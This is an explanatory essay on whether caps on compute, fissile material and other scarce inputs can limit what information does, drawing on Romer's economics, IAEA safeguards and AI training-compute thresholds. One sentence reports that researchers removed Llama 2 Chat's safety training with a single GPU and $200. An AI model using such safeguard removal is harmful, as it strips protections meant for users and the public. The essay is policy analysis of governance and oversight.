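# Can limits on compute, machines, money and attention bound what information can do?

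## The argument: ideas act only through scarce inputs

Unlike most things that people own, sell or regulate, information isn't used up when people use it. A thousand engineers can work from the same design at once and leave it intact for the next thousand. So a government can't ration a theorem, a computer program or a weapon design by quantity, the way it can ration petrol by the litre.

The capping argument holds that limiting scarce inputs also limits the effects of information. A design produces nothing until somebody builds it with machines, materials and labor, and a program does nothing until a computer runs it. Because these inputs are scarce, an authority can limit what people do with a piece of information by restricting the inputs instead of the information itself. Nuclear controls follow this pattern, with inspectors tracking uranium rather than restricting knowledge of physics.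 A good deal of recent policy on artificial intelligence (AI) relies on the same argument.

The argument holds in some cases and fails in others. The economics of growth, particularly Paul Romer's 1990 work, provides the tools for telling these cases apart.

### Rival and non-rival goods

Economists describe goods by two properties, rivalry and excludability. A good is rival if one party's use prevents another from using it at the same time, as with a can of soft drink or an hour of a doctor's time. A good is non-rival if any number of parties can use it at once without diminishing it, as with the Pythagorean theorem. A good is excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treats rivalry as purely technical, while excludability also depends on the law. Software is non-rival whatever the law, but copyright and copy protection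 can make it excludable.

The two properties vary separately. Most of the goods below come from a chart that places everyday goods by both properties. The chart appears in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Integrating nature and knowledge into economics* (2018), a popular account of the work for which Romer shared that year's prize in economics.

| | Easy to keep others out | Hard to keep others out |
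| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival | a can of soft drink, a television | fish in the deep ocean, a space in a shopping-centre car park |
| Non-rival | a coded satellite broadcast, a secret soft-drink recipe | the Pythagorean theorem, a GPS signal |

Romer's example is a parking space at a shopping centre. The centre could post a guard at every space, but the guards would cost more than the spaces are worth. So an input can be perfectly rival and still be hard to withhold from anybody.

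Theft shows the difference between the two rows. Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, took two examples from the newspaper. Two former Du Pont employees had demanded $10 million to keep secret how the company made Lycra, and another firm was making replacement blades for General Electric turbines from drawings it had no right to. Du Pont could still make Lycra and General Electric could still make blades, whereas someone whose car is stolen can no longer use it.

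Skill is also a rival good, though less obviously. The ability to add is tied to a person, who can be in only one place and solve only so many problems at a time. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, whereas a second copy of a blueprint costs next to nothing. Jones (2004) points out in *Growth and Ideas* that even that copy is an object. The sheet of paper is a rival input, and only the design on it is the idea.

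A complement is an input that another input needs in order to have an effect. Coffee beans are a complement of a coffee recipe, and a piano and a pianist are complements of a sonata. The capping argument relies on rival complements, such as the computer that runs a program or the attention a reader gives a news story.

### Output from ideas and objects

Romer wrote production as Y = F(A, X). Y is output, A is the stock of ideas, and X is the full list of rival inputs, such as workers, machines, buildings and materials. F is the rule that turns A and X into output.

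The example in Romer's paper is a hard disk drive. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a 20-megabyte drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers it then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer printed "2 trillion megabytes", evidently a slip for bytes.) To double its output, the firm builds a second factory like the first and hires another 100 workers. It does not pay for the design again, because both factories can use the same drawings. In symbols, for any multiple λ,

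F(A, λX) = λF(A, X).

Economists call this property constant returns to scale in X, and the reasoning behind it the replication argument. Romer described the underlying principle as "both a statement of faith and a definition of relevant initial conditions". If an exact copy of a factory produces less than the original did, the copy was not exact, and the list X is missing an input. The same logic applies to rare inputs. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of an antibiotic that needs scarce ingredients and the most expert chemists. Both belong on the list, and a second laboratory with the same ingredients and equally good chemists still doubles the number of doses.

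Romer used the equation to explain growth, not rationing. If doubling X alone doubles output, then doubling X and improving the ideas must more than double it. In the disk example, 20,000 hours of design work would have produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factory and workers could make. Two factories would then make 6 million megabytes, three times the original output for twice the inputs. Romer used this result to explain how living standards can keep rising, and why firms need some monopoly power to recover the cost of their inventions.

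### The capping argument, step by step

The capping argument takes over the equation and adds a claim about control. It has three premises.

1. Information has effects only in combination with rival inputs. Without them nothing happens: F(A, 0) = 0.
2. For a given stock of information, more of the rival inputs never means less effect.
3. Rival inputs are objects, or people's time, which an authority can count and withhold. It can therefore hold X at or below some cap, C.

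The conclusion is that the effects of information cannot exceed a level that C fixes, however much information people have or come to have.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI policy. It uses the usual division of AI's technical inputs into data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". It describes computing hardware as "a rivalrous physical good that can be identified, counted, and tracked", whereas training data, algorithms and trained models are "easily shareable, non-rivalrous intangible goods". A chip can do only so many operations a second, and while it is running one company's calculation, nobody else can use it. Anyone who wants to run a calculation must own or rent chips, and whoever holds the chips can cut a user off. But once people have downloaded a published algorithm, taking down the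 original doesn't stop them from using it. The paper gives the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Their case for compute rests on more than rivalry. Skilled researchers are rival too, but they are hard to measure and have civil liberties, so a government cannot put a quota on them as it might on chips. Compute is also detectable, since large AI systems need data centres that draw megawatts of power, and a handful of companies control the key steps in making advanced chips. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of collectively run AI, repeats this description two years later. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) is more critical. It argues that compute controls persist because they suit export-control machinery that has worked before, and that they replace a disputed question about which uses of AI are dangerous with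 one about what officials can count. The criticism is partly fair. Being easy to count is a reason to measure an input, but it is not evidence that the danger rises and falls with the amount used.

Sastry and colleagues make a much narrower claim than the general conclusion above. They claim that compute is the input best suited to regulation, and they expect progress in hardware and software to weaken the controls over time.

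### A limit for each stock of ideas is not a ceiling

The premises prove that, for any given stock of ideas A, a cap of C on the rival inputs holds output to F(A, C). The conclusion is that a single limit holds however A changes, which does not follow, because F(A, C) could rise without limit as A grows. The same reasoning would show that, because every whole number has a bigger one above it, some number is bigger than all the rest.

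The conclusion requires a ceiling, which is the largest effect possible under a cap, however good the information becomes. Whether a ceiling exists depends on the rule F. To see this, we can compare two rules, holding X at 10 in both while A rises from 1 to 1,000.

| A (ideas) | Y = A × X | Y = min(A, X) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

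Under the first rule, better ideas make every unit of the rival input more productive, as a faster algorithm does for every chip that runs it. The input is necessary, since output is zero when X = 0, whatever the level of A. But with any fixed X above zero, output can grow without limit as A rises. Under the second rule, output equals the smaller of A and X. For example, a listener with ten free hours can hear only ten hour-long recordings, whether the library holds ten or a thousand.

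The second rule breaks Romer's replication property when A is smaller than X, because extra hours don't help someone who owns only one recording. The rule Y = X × min(A, 10)/10 restores the property, since Y doubles whenever X doubles. It gives the same figures at X = 10, and Y still never exceeds X. Constant returns are therefore compatible with a ceiling but don't guarantee one.

Whether a cap on a rival input limits output depends on the yield, meaning the effect obtained from one unit of that input. With a single rival input and constant returns, total output is Y = X × F(A, 1), where F(A, 1) is the yield. Better information raises the yield. If the yield can rise without limit, output has no ceiling at any cap above zero. If the yield has an upper limit, the ceiling on output is the cap multiplied by that limit. In the first case, a lower cap only delays growth in output. For example,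 if better ideas double the yield every year, cutting the cap to an eighth postpones any given level of output by three years.

Romer's disk drive example shows the difficulty with the argument that scarce inputs cap what ideas can do. A factory with 100 workers makes 2 million megabytes of storage a year from the first design and 3 million from the second, so output rises by half with the same machines and workers. Romer makes the same point about cooking in *Compound Rates of Growth*, an Econlib encyclopedia entry. He concedes the case for a cap when he writes that "the cooking one can do is limited by the supply of ingredients", but he says that growth comes from better recipes.

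Economists who study natural resources faced the same problem, but they hoped that a fixed stock of oil or ore would not limit output. Groth (2015) sets out their results in *Natural resources and economic growth*. If other inputs can easily replace the resource, production can continue without it. If they replace it poorly, output per unit of the resource has an upper limit, at least while techniques stay the same. In the borderline case, where the elasticity of substitution (a measure of how easily one input can replace another) is exactly 1, production is impossible without the resource, but each unit of it can yield any amount of output. An input can therefore be necessary without capping output, and the capping argument needs it to do both.

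Techniques change. In Groth's example, the coal needed for a kilowatt-hour of electricity fell from nearly seven pounds in 1900 to less than one in the 1960s. A cap on coal set in 1900 would therefore have allowed about seven times as much electricity by the 1960s as it did at first. The improvement then stopped. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *How much coal, natural gas, or petroleum is used* puts the American average for 2022 at 1.14 pounds. The two sets of figures may not cover the same power stations, so the small rise means little. But sixty years without a further fall is what one would expect as engineers approach the physical limit set by the fixed amount of heat in a pound of coal. From the 1960s on, a cap on coal would have limited electricity fairly well.

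A defender of capping can answer that a cap on X also slows the growth of A, because researchers need laboratories and computers to produce ideas. This is true, but how much it helps depends on the field. In the simplest model in Jones's *Growth and Ideas*, the flow of new ideas depends on the number of researchers and on the ideas already found. In the plainest version, a fixed number of researchers adds the same number of ideas every year, so A's percentage growth slows, but A still eventually passes any level. This is a toy model, which assumes that useful ideas never run out. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) addresses AI more directly and concludes that a cap on computing would have to be very tight before it dramatically slowed the invention of better algorithms. And because ideas are non-rival, a country that caps its own researchers can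 still use whatever researchers elsewhere publish.

### Four conditions

A cap on a rival input puts a useful limit on what information can do if four things are true.

1. The input is necessary, and nothing cheap can take its place.
2. Its yield has a limit.
3. The meter, meaning whatever counts the use of the input, also counts inputs that belong to other people.
4. The harmful use needs more of the input than ordinary users hold.

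The first is needed because X is a list, and a cap usually falls on only one item. If output is A × (X₁ + X₂) and a regulator caps X₁ at 10, users buy more X₂ instead. In AI, computing power goes to both training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs it afterwards. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes techniques that match the capabilities of the best models by using more inference and no extra training, so a threshold based on training misses them. But both training and inference need chips, so a cap on chips could still bind where a cap on training does not.

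Information can sometimes substitute for a scarce input. Sastry and colleagues worry about the release of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can skip the expensive training. Unlike the chips used for training, the weights can be used by many people at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can build on an existing model by using it to train another of similar ability with much less computing, a method called distillation, or by training it further, typically for under 1% of the original computing. A cap on training is therefore far more effective at controlling the first copy of a model than later ones.

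The second condition holds only if something stops the yield from rising. Heat content limits the yield from coal, and the length of the day limits listening. Where no such limit is known, it is safer to assume that the yield will keep improving for a while. Romer gave a reason for optimism about this. Mixing four of the hundred or so elements in the periodic table in simple proportions gives about 330 billion possible recipes, and laboratories testing a thousand a day would need nearly a million years to try them all. Jones repeats a remark about one such calculation, attributed to the economist George Akerlof, which asks how many of those combinations are like chicken ice cream. This is a good objection, because the ceiling depends on how good the best recipe is, which can't be inferred from the number of untried recipes. A ceiling must also be low enough to prevent the harm in question.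 If each unit can yield at most 50 and the supply is capped at 10 units, the total can reach 500, which is too high to prevent a harm that needs only 300.

The third condition comes from Romer's passing remark that the replication argument assumes an exhaustive list of rival inputs. Effects depend on all the inputs at work, whoever owns them, but a cap is based on the inputs that somebody has counted, usually those that a user has bought or rented. A borrowed input is one that the information puts to work although it belongs to someone else. If a user's budget allows ten machines and the user's program also gets itself running on a thousand machines belonging to strangers, the effects are those of 1,010 machines, but only ten are counted. Sastry and colleagues consider whether hackers might use other people's chips, and answer that the owner can easily expel them after detecting the intrusion.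 That is right for a data centre whose operator watches its power and workload, but much less reassuring for the many small machines that nobody watches. These are closer to Romer's parking spaces, which are rival, privately owned and hardly guarded.

Volunteers can lend computing power, so borrowing it doesn't require a break-in. After a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can run it on their own computers, and their combined computing power may be large even if no single user comes near a limit.

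Oral rehydration therapy, which Jones mentions as one of Romer's favourite ideas, shows what the fourth condition excludes. It treats the dehydration that used to kill millions of children with diarrhoea, and consists of water with a little sugar and a few cheap salts in the right proportions. The recipe needs rival complements, as the first premise of the capping argument requires, but every kitchen has them. If the recipe had been for something harmful, no cap on salt, sugar and water could have stopped people from making it without also stopping them from cooking ordinary meals. A workable cap has to be above what ordinary users need and below what the harmful use needs, and sometimes no such level exists.

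The largest AI systems have relied on specialized chips that few computer users need. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so rules on those chips would affect very few computer users. Work on smaller systems, however, can require only ordinary hardware. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used one graphics processor and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. They accept that limits on compute cannot reliably prevent uses on that scale, and they leave such cases to other kinds of policy.

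## Nuclear weapons: controlling the material because the knowledge has spread

To build a nuclear weapon, a state needs a workable design and several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Any number of states can copy the same design, but each bomb needs its own material. Governments have guarded both, and secrecy about the design has turned out to be the weaker barrier.

### The Nth Country Experiment

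In 1964 American analysts worried about the "Nth country", the next state to get the bomb. That spring the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to act as that country's scientists. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes the rules. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified information. They still needed security clearances, because under American law any weapon design they produced was secret from the moment it existed. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could reveal that they were on the right track.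 Their task was to design a weapon that would have a significant effect on a small nation's foreign relations, even if that nation built only a few.

The laboratory expected this to take a year, but it took nearly three years and about three person-years of work. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, eventually told the physicists that their plutonium bomb would have had a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The physicists thought their design was credible without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

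This is good evidence that secrecy couldn't stop a capable team, but it doesn't show that anyone with access to a library could have done the same. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory and noted some "possible security leak[s]" there, which the government still keeps secret. They never built the bomb. Frank thought that understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints, partly because weapons work depends on tacit knowledge. This practical skill, which people pick up by doing a job alongside others, is also a rival input.

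The report's cost estimates matter more for the capping argument. In one appendix's estimate for a complex that could make five to ten weapons a year, the major expense is producing the plutonium. The plants needed to produce 50 kilograms would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. A country that stole the finished design would save three person-years of physics but still have to pay for the plants and staff. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, likewise call producing fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, the hardest step in building a weapon.

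### How inspectors account for the material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to check that their material stays in peaceful use. It does not limit how much plutonium or uranium a country may own. In effect, the limit applies to the amount used in weapons, and for most countries that limit is zero.

The IAEA uses a unit called the "significant quantity", which its glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...". This amount allows for losses in manufacturing. The agency also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect the loss of one significant quantity. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists these goals alongside the amounts.

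| Material | One significant quantity | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium, separated from spent fuel | 8 kg | one month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |

The goals differ because some materials are closer to being usable in a weapon. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, but would need three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium. Inspectors may have longer deadlines in countries where the agency has found no sign of undeclared activity.

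The thresholds also depend on what inspections cost. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses a threshold of 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because the department makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

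Inspectors check for missing material much as an auditor checks a shop's stock. They take what the plant held at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with a fresh count:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 50 and ships 40, it should have 110. If staff find 108, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Inspectors check the operator's records, weigh and sample the material themselves, and use seals and cameras to watch for removals between visits.

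At most reactors the fuel comes in sealed assemblies, which inspectors can count, so the difference should be exactly zero. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases can't avoid a difference, because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to equipment or ends up in waste. Someone stealing plutonium from such a plant could try to hide the theft within the normal error.

### One percent of a large plant

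Measurement error could hide the diversion of a large amount of plutonium at Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent reactor fuel a year. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, revisits a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which implies that about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium would pass through the plant each year. The expected error in the yearly balance is 1%, or 75 kilograms, which is more than nine significant quantities.

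The 75 kilograms is a standard deviation, so a plant where nothing has been stolen will often show a larger discrepancy. If inspectors want false alarms in no more than 5% of years, and the errors follow the usual bell curve, they have to disregard any shortfall below 1.645 × 75, or about 123 kilograms. A theft would have to be twice that size, about 246 kilograms, to push the measured shortfall over the threshold 95% of the time. That is Miller's figure, and it is more than 30 significant quantities. On the same assumptions, someone who took 8 kilograms over the year would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%.

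Counting more often would help, because less plutonium passes through between counts. Miller found that a weekly inventory could reveal the sudden loss of 8 kilograms. But a full inventory takes about a week, so operators who want frequent counts have to estimate what is inside the equipment while it runs. Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, had such a system, which officials described in 2001 as fully operational. In 2005 the public learned that solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium had leaked from a pipe there over eight months before anyone noticed. The first warning did come from the staff who tracked the material.

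Such discrepancies can take years to clear up even when nobody has stolen anything. By 1994 a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel had 69 kilograms unaccounted for, much of it apparently stuck in the equipment. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and by November 1996 had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kilograms.

Lyman observes that the IAEA's expected error for reprocessing was 1% in both 1990 and 2001, and concludes that measurement had hardly improved. The agency's 2022 glossary still lists 1%, but it dates these values to the 1970s, so the unchanged figure is weak evidence about modern instruments. Inspectors also don't rely on the material balance alone, since a thief has to get the plutonium past the cameras and out of the building. The bigger worry is that these systems depend on cooperation, which an inspector can't count on in a country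 that wants a bomb. The team that developed Rokkasho's safeguards called the full cooperation of the agency, the state and the operator the most important factor in their success.

### How well the case meets the four conditions

Despite the measurement error, fissile material meets the conditions for a useful cap unusually well. Every nuclear weapon needs it, and it has no cheap substitute. Better designers can make a weapon with less of it, but a chain reaction requires some minimum amount, which limits how many weapons a given stock can produce. The American and IAEA figures for plutonium differ by only a factor of two, whereas engineers once got a sevenfold improvement from coal.

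Inspection of other people's material is good but incomplete. Inspectors can discover a theft of plutonium if they check the stock it came from. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency inspected only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan. Even in fully covered countries, an operator can borrow material from another plant during an inspection, so that the same material is counted twice.

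The last condition, that the harmful use needs more than ordinary users hold, is true of households but not of the nuclear industry. A plant like Rokkasho would handle more than 900 significant quantities of plutonium a year. Any limit high enough to let such a plant operate would also allow enough plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors therefore have to track the material itself, which is feasible because so few such plants exist.

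### Making the controlled material

The most serious weakness is that states can make their own fissile material. In the notation used earlier, weapons are a function F(A, X) of knowledge A and fissile material X. But X also depends on knowledge, since X = G(A, Z), where Z stands for natural uranium, machinery and electricity. Better knowledge therefore increases the supply of the material that inspectors are trying to control. A cap on X works only if inspectors can find where people make it, and the full accounting rules don't apply to uranium until it is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich.

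Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine, does this efficiently. In the early 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch company affiliated with URENCO, the European enrichment consortium. The Dispatch's *The Lasting Legacy of A.Q. Khan* (2021) says Khan used the job to steal restricted centrifuge drawings. The technology became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. The Carnegie Endowment's chronology of Khan's career (2005) gives even more weight to his knowledge of which companies sold the components, though this was less obviously secret.

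Khan then sold what he had learned. His network supplied Iran and Libya with centrifuge designs, components and some complete machines, and also gave Libya weapon designs, according to the US government's sanctions announcement, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities*. The United States believes North Korea also received centrifuge technology. Because a design is non-rival, Khan could sell it to several countries while Pakistan kept using it.

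The customers bought hardware too, which supports the case for capping. Iran Watch's profile *Abdul Qadeer Khan* mentions a factory in Malaysia that made key centrifuge parts. If drawings had been enough, nobody would have needed that factory. Governments also control exports of centrifuge parts for this reason. But those controls cover ordinary industrial goods as well as specialized ones, and they are much harder to enforce than a count of plutonium.

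In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) doubts that export controls can prevent proliferation. Kemp concludes from the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries that nearly all states could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials. Fourteen countries did so with what Kemp calls "a minimum of technical and human resources" (reported in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). The technology had not advanced, while the countries' own industries had improved. Secret centrifuge plants are also extremely hard to detect, so Kemp recommends that institutions concentrate on why states want weapons.

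Kemp's evidence concerns governments, which have engineers, land and time. A terrorist group would find it much harder to build an enrichment plant, and would more plausibly get a bomb by stealing material. So the accounts of nuclear material may constrain terrorists better than they constrain states. It is hard to tell from the record how much they have constrained states. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and that didn't happen. But if Kemp is right that many countries could have built weapons, much of the explanation is that they chose not to.

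### The comparison with computer chips

Sastry and colleagues give the controls more credit. They think inspections, export rules and careful records probably helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons and prevent nuclear terrorism, and they find this encouraging for controls on AI chips. They compare a data centre to an enrichment plant and a chip to a single centrifuge. They suggest regulators could track advanced chips from the factory to the data centre, using unique identifiers, tamper-proofing and inspections.

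Chips would be easier to control in some ways. Between 6 and 59 companies make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear export lists, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Chips also come as separate items, like fuel assemblies, so an inspector's count should balance exactly, without a 1% error that could conceal a theft. But chips aren't radioactive, so smuggled ones are harder to detect at a border.

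An inspector learns less from locating chips than from locating highly enriched uranium. The uranium has few uses, so an unexplained stock of it is suspicious. The chips in a data centre might be used to forecast the weather one week and to train a dangerous model the next. An inspector would have to find out what the chips were computing, which their owners have good commercial reasons to keep private.

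Copying is a worse problem, because someone who copies a trained model's weights gets the product of the expensive step, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to find the plutonium. The nuclear equivalent would be a way to copy enriched uranium. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel, and they argue for introducing controls before powerful models are widely available. Nuclear rules, by contrast, developed over decades, largely in response to crises.

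A threshold for computing power would also need revising much more often than one for nuclear material, because chips and algorithms keep improving. The IAEA published its figure of 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium in 1980 and still uses it, because the physics of a chain reaction hasn't changed.

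## Limits on the computing power used to train AI

A training threshold is an amount of computing above which training an AI model is illegal or gives the developer legal duties for the model. It is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication, counted over the whole training run.

A developer can estimate in advance how many operations training will take. The total is roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has about 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion, or 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). An inspector can instead estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and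 training might use 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, while a single chip would need almost 800 years.

Nobody crosses a threshold of that size by accident, and most companies never come near it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, calls such thresholds an "initial filter" for models that may be high-risk. It also records a dispute about which computing to count. Some researchers would count only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Others would add post-training, in which developers teach it to solve problems and follow instructions, or even the computing that runs the finished model.

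The European Union, California and New York have all written thresholds into law.

| Law | Threshold | What follows above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission presumes "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents, with extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. |
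| New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Similar duties to California's. |

METR, which tests what AI systems can do, lists a guide for laboratory staff in its *Notes*. The guide covers these laws and an Illinois measure, SB 315.

None of these laws caps training compute, so a company that meets its duties may train a model as large as it can afford. The EU's threshold isn't final, since a developer can argue that its model is safe despite crossing it, and the Commission can designate a risky model that falls below it. The Act also requires the Commission to update the threshold as algorithms and chips improve.

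### A proposal for an actual cap

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress toward AI much smarter than people. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone keeping more than 16 H100s together, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to put them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

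The cap is lower than the amount of computation used to train some well-known models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. People could keep using both models, but nobody could legally train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

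*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) divides the ways of enforcing a cap on AI training compute into two groups. Governments can restrict access to the hardware through licences and export controls, or they can have it configured so that large clusters won't run unauthorised jobs.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because they reason that better algorithms could keep improving AI under the cap. Their draft prohibits work that advances toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, and inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers and relying on whistleblowers. In the notation used earlier, the draft caps the rival input X and also tries to keep the ideas, A, from growing. Limits on research give up much of the advantage that Sastry and colleagues saw in regulating chips instead of people, but it is hard to see how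 a cap could last without them, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

### How fast the required compute falls

If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C FLOP today will take C/rᵗ FLOP after t years. Published estimates of r range from about 3 to 60.

The low figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of scale. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. It therefore fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

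The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher about models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took a series of scores on an index that combines several benchmarks and, for each score, fitted a line through the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about 60 a year, while the median slope implies a factor of 16. Taking other evidence into account, Scher expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

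Much of the difference comes from what the two estimates include. Ho and colleagues studied pretraining only, while the benchmark scores also reflect post-training. OpenAI improved its models a great deal through post-training in 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than its weaker predecessor GPT-4.5. Post-training had used a small part of total training compute and improved models a lot, so AI companies put their limited compute there.

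Scher also measured how little compute other developers need to match an ability that somebody has already reached, which is narrower than progress in general. These developers can distill a small model from a large existing one. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. More recently, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model was distilled from larger Qwen3 models, and it reasons at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

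Few developers disclose their training compute, so each line in an analysis like Scher's may rest on a handful of models. Epoch AI notes that this method sometimes produces absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold fall in required compute in a year. Statistical models like that of Ho and colleagues have a different weakness, because they can rely on the assumption that all developers have equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make one such estimate of progress up to nine times too fast. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is a tenfold fall a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

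The catch-up rate matters more for a threshold, because the concern is that somebody will reach a known and dangerous ability with less computing than the law covers. So 3 is probably too low. But 60 depends heavily on a few models, and 10 seems a more reasonable central figure.

### Three years of erosion

The table is for an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, just enough to reach the EU's threshold. It shows how much compute the same ability would need after three years, and how long the training would take on H100s running at 40% of their top speed.

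| Yearly factor | Compute after three years | Time on one H100 | Time on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 29 years | 22 months |
| 10 | 10²² FLOP | 9½ months | 18 days |
| 20 | 1.25 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5 weeks | 2 days |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 32 hours | 2 hours |

After three years, the training still requires a serious investment if the factor is 3, but only one chip and some waiting if it is 20.

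A stricter threshold only delays a given ability. By the same formula, lowering the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP delays it by log 10 / log r years, which is about two years if r is 3 and nine months if r is 20. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, can do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. An ability that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP would come within their reach after three and a half years if r is 3, or 16 months if r is 20.

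A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep up with algorithmic progress. If it divided the threshold by 3 each year, the limit would fall from 10²⁵ to 3.7 × 10²³ in three years, and each cut would extend the rule to more companies, universities and eventually hobbyists. Algorithmic progress thus gradually removes the fourth condition set out earlier, that the harmful use needs more of the input than ordinary users hold.

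The lower rows of the table may well be too pessimistic. Each assumes that the rate will hold for three years and apply even to small training runs, but some algorithms improve efficiency only at large scale. In experiments cited by Epoch AI, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. A method that saves a great deal of compute in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore save much less in one of 10²¹. If a cap held worldwide, small developers would also have no new large models to distill, although the existing ones would still be available.

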